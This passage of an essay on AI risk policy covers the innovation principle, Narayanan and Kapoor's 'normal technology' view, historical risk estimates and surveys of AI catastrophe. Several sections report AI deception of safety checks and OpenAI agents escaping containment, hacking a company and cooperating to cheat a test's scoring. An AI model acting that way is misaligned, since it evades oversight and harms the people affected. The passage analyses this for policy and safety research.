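Since 2013, a European industry group has promoted an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should fully assess and address any proposed policy's effect on innovation. The European Commission has adopted a version of it. Critics suspect that companies want to use it to neutralise precaution.

Much depends on the word "address". On a strong reading, officials must prevent any loss of innovation, whatever the danger. On a weak reading, they must count lost innovation as a cost. The weak reading is compatible with weak precaution, because both require officials to compare the costs of two errors, restricting a harmless technology and permitting a harmful one. An official who wants the lowest expected cost should restrict a technology if:

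*L* > [P(harmless)/P(harmful)] × [*C*ᵣ/*C*ₚ]

Here *L* is how many times more likely the latest evidence would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless. The probabilities are those the official held before seeing that evidence. *C*ᵣ is how much worse it is to restrict a harmless technology than to permit it, and *C*ₚ is how much worse it is to permit a harmful technology than to restrict it.

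Suppose the chance of harm is 10 percent, so the first ratio is 9. If wrongly permitting the technology is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, the right side is 0.009. The official should then restrict it unless the evidence is at least 111 times as likely if the technology is harmless as if it is harmful. If wrongly restricting it is instead 100 times as bad as wrongly permitting it, the right side is 900, and she should allow it unless the evidence is more than 900 times as likely if the technology is harmful. The formula can therefore support either precaution or innovation, depending on how bad each mistake would be.

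It also shows when to wait for a test. Suppose test scores follow bell curves of equal width, and harmful technologies score higher on average than harmless ones. If the gap between the averages is one standard deviation, a harmless technology would score low enough to pass only about once in 80,000 tests, so the official might as well restrict the technology without waiting for the result. If the gap is three standard deviations, a harmless technology would pass about 47 percent of the time, and the test could change her decision.

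Some regulators run "sandboxes", which are supervised trials of limited size and length. These reduce the harm from wrongly permitting something and also produce evidence. They work better for a particular use of AI, such as a medical device, than for a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list in advance.

The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* concludes that governments can at least partly overcome the tension between precaution and innovation. But a shared method does not produce agreement about AI, because people disagree enormously about how likely harm is and how serious each error would be.

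### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a detailed version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

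Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades even if its capabilities improve quickly, because companies must build products and organisations must learn to use them. Electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

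Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where errors have the worst consequences. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the infection first. The error came to light only after hospitals had used the tool on patients.

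Narayanan and Kapoor think harm comes mainly from how people deploy AI, so they want governments to regulate its uses and build resilience. Like Winter and Bullock, they want whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and they propose early warning systems and compulsory incident reports. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. The methods are already widely known, and training costs keep falling. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could also affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

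Narayanan and Kapoor also reject policies based on estimates of the chance of human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record and nobody has a precise model of it. They therefore regard such estimates as personal judgements. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the dispute that followed when an Anthropic researcher put the risk above 10 percent within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can reliably calculate the effects of restrictions, which might even make catastrophe more likely. They also still object on political grounds, as they did in their newsletter, to restricting people because of controversial fears.

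They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Most of their proposals meet this standard. Their support for freely available models is an exception because, as they acknowledge, such models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend promoting these models cautiously while preparing to change course.

### What they accepted in 2026

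Kapoor and Narayanan clarified their view of misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. Safety then depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well people have prepared.

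Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches for security flaws. It has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it, yet it became a core tool for defenders. During the transition, 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information.

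They do not rule out precaution, but they say it needs a stronger justification than a response to proven harm does, especially if it restricts people who are not directly responsible or bypasses normal lawmaking. They believe that limiting access to advanced AI would gain a few months at most. But they admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which weakens their case for relying on it. Even a few months may be valuable to a government that has not prepared.

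That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while announcing a new research organisation. They charted views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share one quadrant, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every bottleneck. Defenders of existing institutions occupy the opposite one. Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves in a third, which takes both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

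Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it regularly. The 2025 essay had predicted that such automation would increase gradually. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in the group's first tests, and the group sees AI's performance on open-ended work falling further behind its performance on tasks with checkable answers, where progress has been rapid. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects, and call resilience the most neglected defence.

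Automated AI research would make it harder to defend going ahead and correcting mistakes than fast progress alone would. A company could use its own AI systems to build much more capable ones before outsiders had any experience with either. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits but not necessarily an accident or theft at the company.

### When people cannot learn from mistakes

Trial and error works only if people can survive a mistake, notice it and find out what caused it.

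Self-driving cars meet these conditions well, because a crash is obvious and everyone knows whose car was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo became the market leader. Social media is a harder case because researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies have felt less pressure to change them and regulators have acted slowly. Asbestos was worse still, because proof of its harm came too late. Better monitoring can make harms easier to see and attribute, but it would not help society recover from a mistake too severe to survive.

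The defenders reply that catastrophes usually pass through stages at which people can stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system must perform well in less important tasks before anyone trusts it with critical ones. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down long before it could endanger humanity.

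A system that behaved well until it had enough power to do serious damage would undermine this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception and add safeguards outside the system. These layers help more if they fail independently. Suppose each of three checks catches a dangerous system 80 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, the system passes all three only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But if one dangerous system in ten can deceive every check, at least 10 percent will get through, however many similar checks developers add.

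The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several parts of this case, including the claims that adoption will be slow and that people can control AI without giving it the right goals. It also objects to treating catastrophic loss of control as a "speculative" risk and giving it low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor use that word for risks that further research might show to be zero, such as the risk from an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth. That possibility is a good reason to do the research, but not to neglect precautions in the meantime. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual early effects would not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

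The defenders' reply could weaken if evidence showed that systems pass every test in minor roles and then cause serious harm in major ones, or that they learn to deceive faster than developers learn to catch them. It could also weaken if organisations hand critical decisions to AI without trying it elsewhere first, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of adoption a key measure to track. Attackers might also keep an advantage for years, even though the people defending against them have the same tools. Military AI would need a separate assessment, because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude it from their analysis.

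The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 provide evidence on both sides. The mistake was survivable and visible, and people could identify the developer responsible. But the agents did the damage by escaping containment, so having to earn an organisation's trust gradually offered no protection.

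## Whether the probability of catastrophe can be estimated

The four positions differ partly on whether anyone can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Jones's models depend on such an estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can make a reliable one, and defenders of maximin treat the lack of one as a reason for caution. Scientists have estimated the chances of rare disasters before, and some of those estimates have since been tested against evidence.

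### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction across the planet. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible, but others kept checking. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fullest calculation in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded.

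"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) examines whether a nuclear explosion could set the air on fire, without calculating a probability. It compares the energy that a region of burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, because the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report assumes a rate near the highest that physics allowed. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, and were about 1.6 times as large where the margin was smallest.

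The true margin was probably much wider than a factor of 1.6, because the calculation already included the pessimistic assumption about fusion. Konopinski and his co-authors also found that a bomb would have to heat an enormous volume of air even to approach the danger point. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

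A more famous number comes from Arthur Compton, who ran the wartime project's laboratory in Chicago. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that any such probability had existed, and LA-602 contains none. In his 1956 memoir, Compton had described a stricter test, that nobody should build the bomb without first firmly concluding that it could not explode the air or the sea. Buck may have misunderstood him, or Compton may have been describing his own rough judgement. Either way, the story is poor evidence that the physicists chose an acceptable probability of catastrophe and found that the bomb's risk was below it.

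Later evidence supports the calculation. Countries have since set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, the largest about 2,000 times as powerful as the first test. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood showed that neither the air nor the oceans can sustain a spreading nuclear reaction. But American bomb designers made a serious error in a different fusion calculation. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout injured people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

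Any very small calculated probability therefore has to allow for a mistake in the calculation. Hopster cites a point by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who argued that the chance of a flaw in an analysis can dwarf the probability the analysis produces. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the probability of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which is 1,000 times the figure they calculated. More precise arithmetic would barely change the total risk, but an independent check of the argument could greatly reduce it.

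### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

A nuclear reactor can fail in thousands of ways, so no single physical argument can establish that it is safe. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the team's *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in October 1975. Large commercial reactors had no record of meltdowns, so the team calculated the probability of a meltdown from smaller failures that engineers had seen many times, an approach now called probabilistic risk assessment.

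The team started with events that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe. For each event, it drew an "event tree" that branched according to whether each safety system then worked or failed. It used a "fault tree" to work backwards from the failure of a system to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it. The team multiplied the probabilities of faults that all had to occur for the system to fail, and added the probabilities when any one fault was enough. Adding is accurate if the probabilities are small.

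Suppose a coolant leak happens once in 100 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Two pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails on one occasion in 100. Both need the same power supply, which fails on one occasion in 1,000. The chance that no water arrives is:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

Multiplying by the frequency of leaks gives damage to the reactor core about once in 90,000 reactor-years. The shared power supply causes ten-elevenths of that risk, so an engineer who forgot it would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11. The plant's core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all such sequences. For the two American plants that Rasmussen's team studied in detail, it was about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

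Critics concentrated on failures with a shared cause. Two parts that each fail once in 100 times will fail together once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, and once in 100 if they always fail together. When the team did not know how closely two failures were linked, it often took the geometric mean of these limits, one in 1,000, although it had no physical reason to prefer that figure. In March 1975, before the final report appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled many of the plant's safety systems at once.

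The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method but found that the study's margins of error were far too small, and it could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which had compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

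The accident at Three Mile Island partly vindicated Rasmussen. Regulators had worried most about a sudden break in a very large pipe, but his team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. In the accident, a valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

The overall estimate by Rasmussen's team, one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, is harder to check. Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, counting the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8 percent. This casts doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it, especially since the team never studied the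 Soviet design used at Chernobyl. The American record is even weaker evidence against the estimate. The United States has had one accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one in that time would be 22 percent even if the estimate were exactly right.

Researchers can also learn from near misses. For each recorded malfunction, they estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, add up these chances and divide by the years of operation. In 1982 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory applied this method to American reactor records from the 1970s and estimated the chance of severe core damage at between one in 600 and one in 200 per reactor-year, far above Rasmussen's figure. Most of their total came from Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry, and an industry institute calculated a much lower rate from the same events. Estimates based on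 near misses with nuclear weapons likewise depend on how close researchers judge each one came to catastrophe.

Nuclear regulators kept using probabilistic risk assessment but became more careful with its overall risk estimates. The method is most useful for finding a plant's weakest point and for comparing two designs, since errors common to both partly cancel out. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of safety rules across industries, reports that American operators must show a core-damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. British regulators rely less on numerical limits and ask operators to show that the cost of reducing risk further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

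### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Engineers can test thousands of pumps, but climate scientists have only one planet. They summarise much of their uncertainty in a quantity called climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Martin Weitzman looked at the studies available in 2007 and inferred about a 5 percent chance that it exceeded 7°C and a 1 percent chance that it exceeded 10°C. The range has since narrowed. His broader argument, which he published in 2009 and called the dismal theorem, was that uncertainty about such extremes could overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. It has four steps:

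1. Let *C* be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let *Y* be its natural logarithm. If consumption falls to a tenth, *Y* is −2.3. Suppose that *Y* follows a bell curve.
2. Nobody knows how wide the curve is, and people have to estimate its spread from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that the data allow produces a different curve, called Student's *t*-distribution. It has fat tails.
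3. With the utility function that Gollier and his co-authors used, an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−*γ*), which equals e^(−*γY*). This grows exponentially as *Y* falls.
4. To find the expected value of an extra unit, multiply its value in each outcome by the probability density *f*(*y*) and add up the results:

E[e^(−*γY*)] = ∫ e^(−*γy*) *f*(*y*) d*y*

On a bell curve with a known spread, the density shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite. In a fat tail, the density shrinks only as a power of *y*, so the exponential outgrows it and the total becomes infinite. The table compares the two cases with *γ* at 2, using a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

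| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Value × density, bell curve | Value × density, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| A thousandth | 1 million | 0.00002 | 1,300 |
| A millionth | 1 trillion | Practically 0 | 88 million |

Taken literally, the theorem means that people today should give up any amount to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. Collecting more data makes the tail thinner, but no amount of data makes it thin enough for the total to be finite.

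The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One is that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. This implies that society would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, yet countries spend modest sums on protection against asteroids. In his own model of the climate and the economy, catastrophe required a combination of very high climate sensitivity, very severe damage and a failure by governments to respond. Governments can tighten their policies if warming is worse than they expected.

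Nordhaus's first point refutes the literal conclusion, and Weitzman agreed that nobody should act on an infinite number. Someone then has to decide how bad the worst outcome can be. In the fat-tailed example, lowering the minimum possible consumption from a thousandth of today's level to a millionth multiplies the total by more than 50,000. Nobody has data to choose between those limits, so a precise cost-benefit result may mostly reflect an untested assumption. Nordhaus's second point depends on warning signs in the climate appearing early enough. Hopster objects that the best guesses of economists such as Nordhaus can be falsely precise and tend to neglect the most catastrophic outcomes.

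No observation can test the theorem itself, because it is a mathematical result about what follows from certain assumptions. It also applies to any threat whose spread of possible outcomes is unknown, including pandemics and advanced AI, so a government cannot use it to decide which threat to deal with first.

### Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Researchers cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from thousands of tests, as engineers can for a pump failure, or from an accepted physical calculation like the one in LA-602. Most published probabilities therefore come from asking people for their judgement. The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about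 10 percent replied.

The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was about 18 percent, because some people gave very high answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. A quarter put it at 1 percent or less, according to the quartiles that Hanania cites in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

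The median had doubled in a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the same question then had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The 2026 paper put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, whose mean answer was about 50 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the same may be true of those who choose to answer a survey.

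Wording can also change the answers greatly. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. Because two descriptions of similar events produced dates 56 years apart, a single figure for human extinction deserves little confidence.

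Forecasting panels use tighter definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10 percent of the people alive, or over 800 million people. The experts gave separate estimates for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people by 2030.

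| AI catastrophe by | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The pace of progress therefore multiplies the long-run estimates by five. Counting less severe outcomes as catastrophes changes the figures even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), MIT researchers questioned 272 experts over three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. These experts rated 18 of 24 AI risks as more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or large-scale damage to democracy. Much of the gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore come from their different definitions of catastrophe.

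Even careful readers can misunderstand what a panel has predicted. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario and then corrected the mistake, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

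### Experts and trained forecasters

Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually no more than a year or two ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated long-term risks. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

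Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Much of the disagreement was about how the world works in general, such as how quickly societies change and how readily they adapt to threats. No short-term event was likely to settle it.

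Superforecasters and experts differ less about smaller disasters, which superforecasters consider slightly more likely than experts do. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for the experts. Both groups can draw on a long record of cyberattacks and industrial accidents when estimating this risk, but there is no record of extinctions caused by technology.

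Short-term predictions provide a partial check on long-term forecasts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But people's accuracy on such questions was only weakly related to their views on extinction, so the review could not show which group's forecasts for 2100 to trust.

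Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked the forecasts of another group, mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts were about right on most tests related to AI research. That accuracy is a reason to take their expectations about capabilities seriously, but it is little evidence of whether those capabilities will kill people.

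### What laboratory staff said in September 2026

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that current models pose a low risk and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

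Others gave figures that are hard to compare with his. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the risk to a coin toss without specifying a period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70 percent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down.

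These people know more than most about unreleased systems, but they are not a representative sample. Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, interviewed Nanda and Irving as part of a series. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented. Some outsiders dismiss such warnings as marketing. That explains executives' warnings better than those of Coxon, who gave up his job, though his sincerity does not make his forecast accurate.

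Opinion outside the companies is just as divided. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a poll in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the probability at 60 to 80 percent, some respondents thought the risk was low, and others said too little is known to estimate it.

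None of these figures is precise enough for the calculations that depend on them. For example, in one case of Jones's second model, the largest acceptable risk of extinction is 7.1 percent. If officials treated the surveys' wider question as one about extinction, the 2023 median of 5 percent would favour adopting AI and the 2024 median of 10 percent would favour rejecting it. The surveys do support the weaker conclusion that many well-informed people consider the danger far from negligible. Even a 1 percent chance would be worth a great deal of effort to reduce.

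### Setting a threshold without a frequency

A government that cannot estimate the probability of a threat may still be able to judge whether the threat is a real possibility. Defenders of precaution often say that the worse a threat is, the less evidence they need before acting. Hopster applies this rule only to threats that already meet a minimum standard of evidence, which is the same however large the harm. Without that minimum, people could justify action against a baseless threat by imagining a large enough disaster. The fear that 5G phone masts cause mass illness does not meet the standard because it has no credible scientific basis.

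To judge whether a threat meets the standard, Hopster suggests asking:

- whether scientists understand the mechanism that would cause the harm
- whether independent lines of evidence support it
- how far experts agree, and how good their grounds are
- whether the system is prone to surprises
- whether anything similar has happened before

Burning the atmosphere was a real possibility by these standards when Teller raised it, because fusion was a known mechanism and nobody had yet done the calculation. Once the physics ruled it out, it no longer met the standards. Such a threshold can therefore trigger urgent research without committing a government to permanent restrictions. Hopster adds that research is a good response when a field is young, but a poor one when the system is inherently unpredictable and more study would not reduce the uncertainty soon.

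Hopster would also multiply a model's estimate of the chance of disaster by the chance that the model is right. A 10 percent estimate from a model with a 50 percent chance of being right would become 5 percent. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson object that weak evidence would then justify less precaution, when it should often justify more. Hopster replies that multiplication works if people first settle on the worst realistic outcome, because they then don't need to consider anything worse. But multiplying the two numbers gives the full risk only if the disaster cannot happen when the model is wrong. The formula for flawed calculations includes the chance that the model is wrong and the disaster happens anyway, which could be most of the risk for a threat like atmospheric ignition.

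When the evidence supports only a range, such as 0.001 to 10 percent, Hopster proposes that officials plan for the top of the range if the whole range is realistic. This guards against wishful thinking, but it can also give too much weight to threats that nobody has studied. Research usually narrows a range, so an unstudied threat may have a higher upper limit than one that scientists understand well. Officials therefore need evidence for the upper limit as well as for the threat itself.

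The evidence is strong for some of the steps that could lead to an AI catastrophe and weak for others. SmartMania reports that after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat it. The incident is direct evidence that AI systems can work together towards goals their developers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that such systems could overpower humanity, which has no precedent. Loss of control meets the modest threshold needed to justify research, monitoring and preparation, but whether it meets the higher threshold for a ban depends on the evidence for the later steps.

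Asking people whether a catastrophe is plausible does not settle whether its probability can be estimated, because people can call a danger plausible while giving it a probability of 1 percent or 50 percent. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), about 64 percent called this very or somewhat plausible, and fewer than 8 percent called it not at all plausible.

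Vivid stories make the probability of catastrophe harder to estimate, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a probability of about 11 percent. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by refuting one story and ignoring the rest. Twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 1 percent chance, give a combined risk of about 18 percent. Officials can guard against both errors by asking what evidence supports the weakest step in each story, and whether the disaster could still happen without that step. The same questions apply to the harms that a precaution might cause.

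## How climate policy acted while the science was uncertain

Since the 1970s, scientists have had good reason to expect that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, but for four decades they could not say whether the warming would be moderate or severe. Governments had to choose climate policies without knowing which to expect.

### The Charney report

In 1979 the White House's science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how reliable existing predictions of global warming were. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth's surface by about 3°C, "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". The warming caused by a doubling is called climate sensitivity, and Weitzman later worried about its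 extreme values.

Charney's group started from well-understood physics. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts of extra heat per square metre, a figure they trusted to within 25 percent. *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* (Hausfather, 2018) reports that this heat would cause a little over 1°C of warming on its own. Feedbacks then change the total. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and changes in clouds can add to the warming or reduce it. The more realistic computer models gave between 2 and 3.5°C, and the group widened that range to allow for the models' errors. They also looked for overlooked effects that might make the warming negligible and found none.

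The group expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4 percent a year, and 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2 percent. But the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might have no warning until a substantial change was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that convened the group, wrote in the foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

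Forty years of measurements fit the estimate well. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* compares a 21 percent rise in carbon dioxide with warming of about 0.66°C, roughly what a sensitivity of 2.5°C would produce. The comparison is rough because other gases and air pollution also affected temperatures and the oceans had not finished warming.

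### A range that hardly moved

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body founded in 1988 to assess climate research, used Charney's range in its first three reports. The 1979 row below gives Charney's estimate, and the other rows give the IPCC's. Since 2001, the IPCC has used "likely" to mean a chance of at least 66 percent.

| Year | Range for climate sensitivity | Best estimate |
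|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None given |
| 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None given |
| 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

It therefore took 42 years to halve the width of the range. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist whom Hausfather interviewed, thinks researchers learned a great deal in that time. In his view, Charney's group knew so little about the climate that its margin of error should have been much wider. Later scientists were more realistic about what they did not know, so the range narrowed less than it otherwise would have.

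The lower limit fell again in 2013 because studies based on measured temperatures had produced estimates of around 2°C. Researchers later found that such studies tend to underestimate eventual warming, because some feedbacks grow stronger as more of the ocean warms. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a 2021 IPCC chapter, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues combined this finding with better observations of clouds and evidence from ancient climates.

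High values are harder to exclude than low ones because of the way feedbacks enter the calculation. Let *F* be the extra heat from doubled carbon dioxide, and let *λ* be the extra heat the Earth sheds to space for each degree it warms. The planet stops warming when the two balance:

warming = *F*/*λ*

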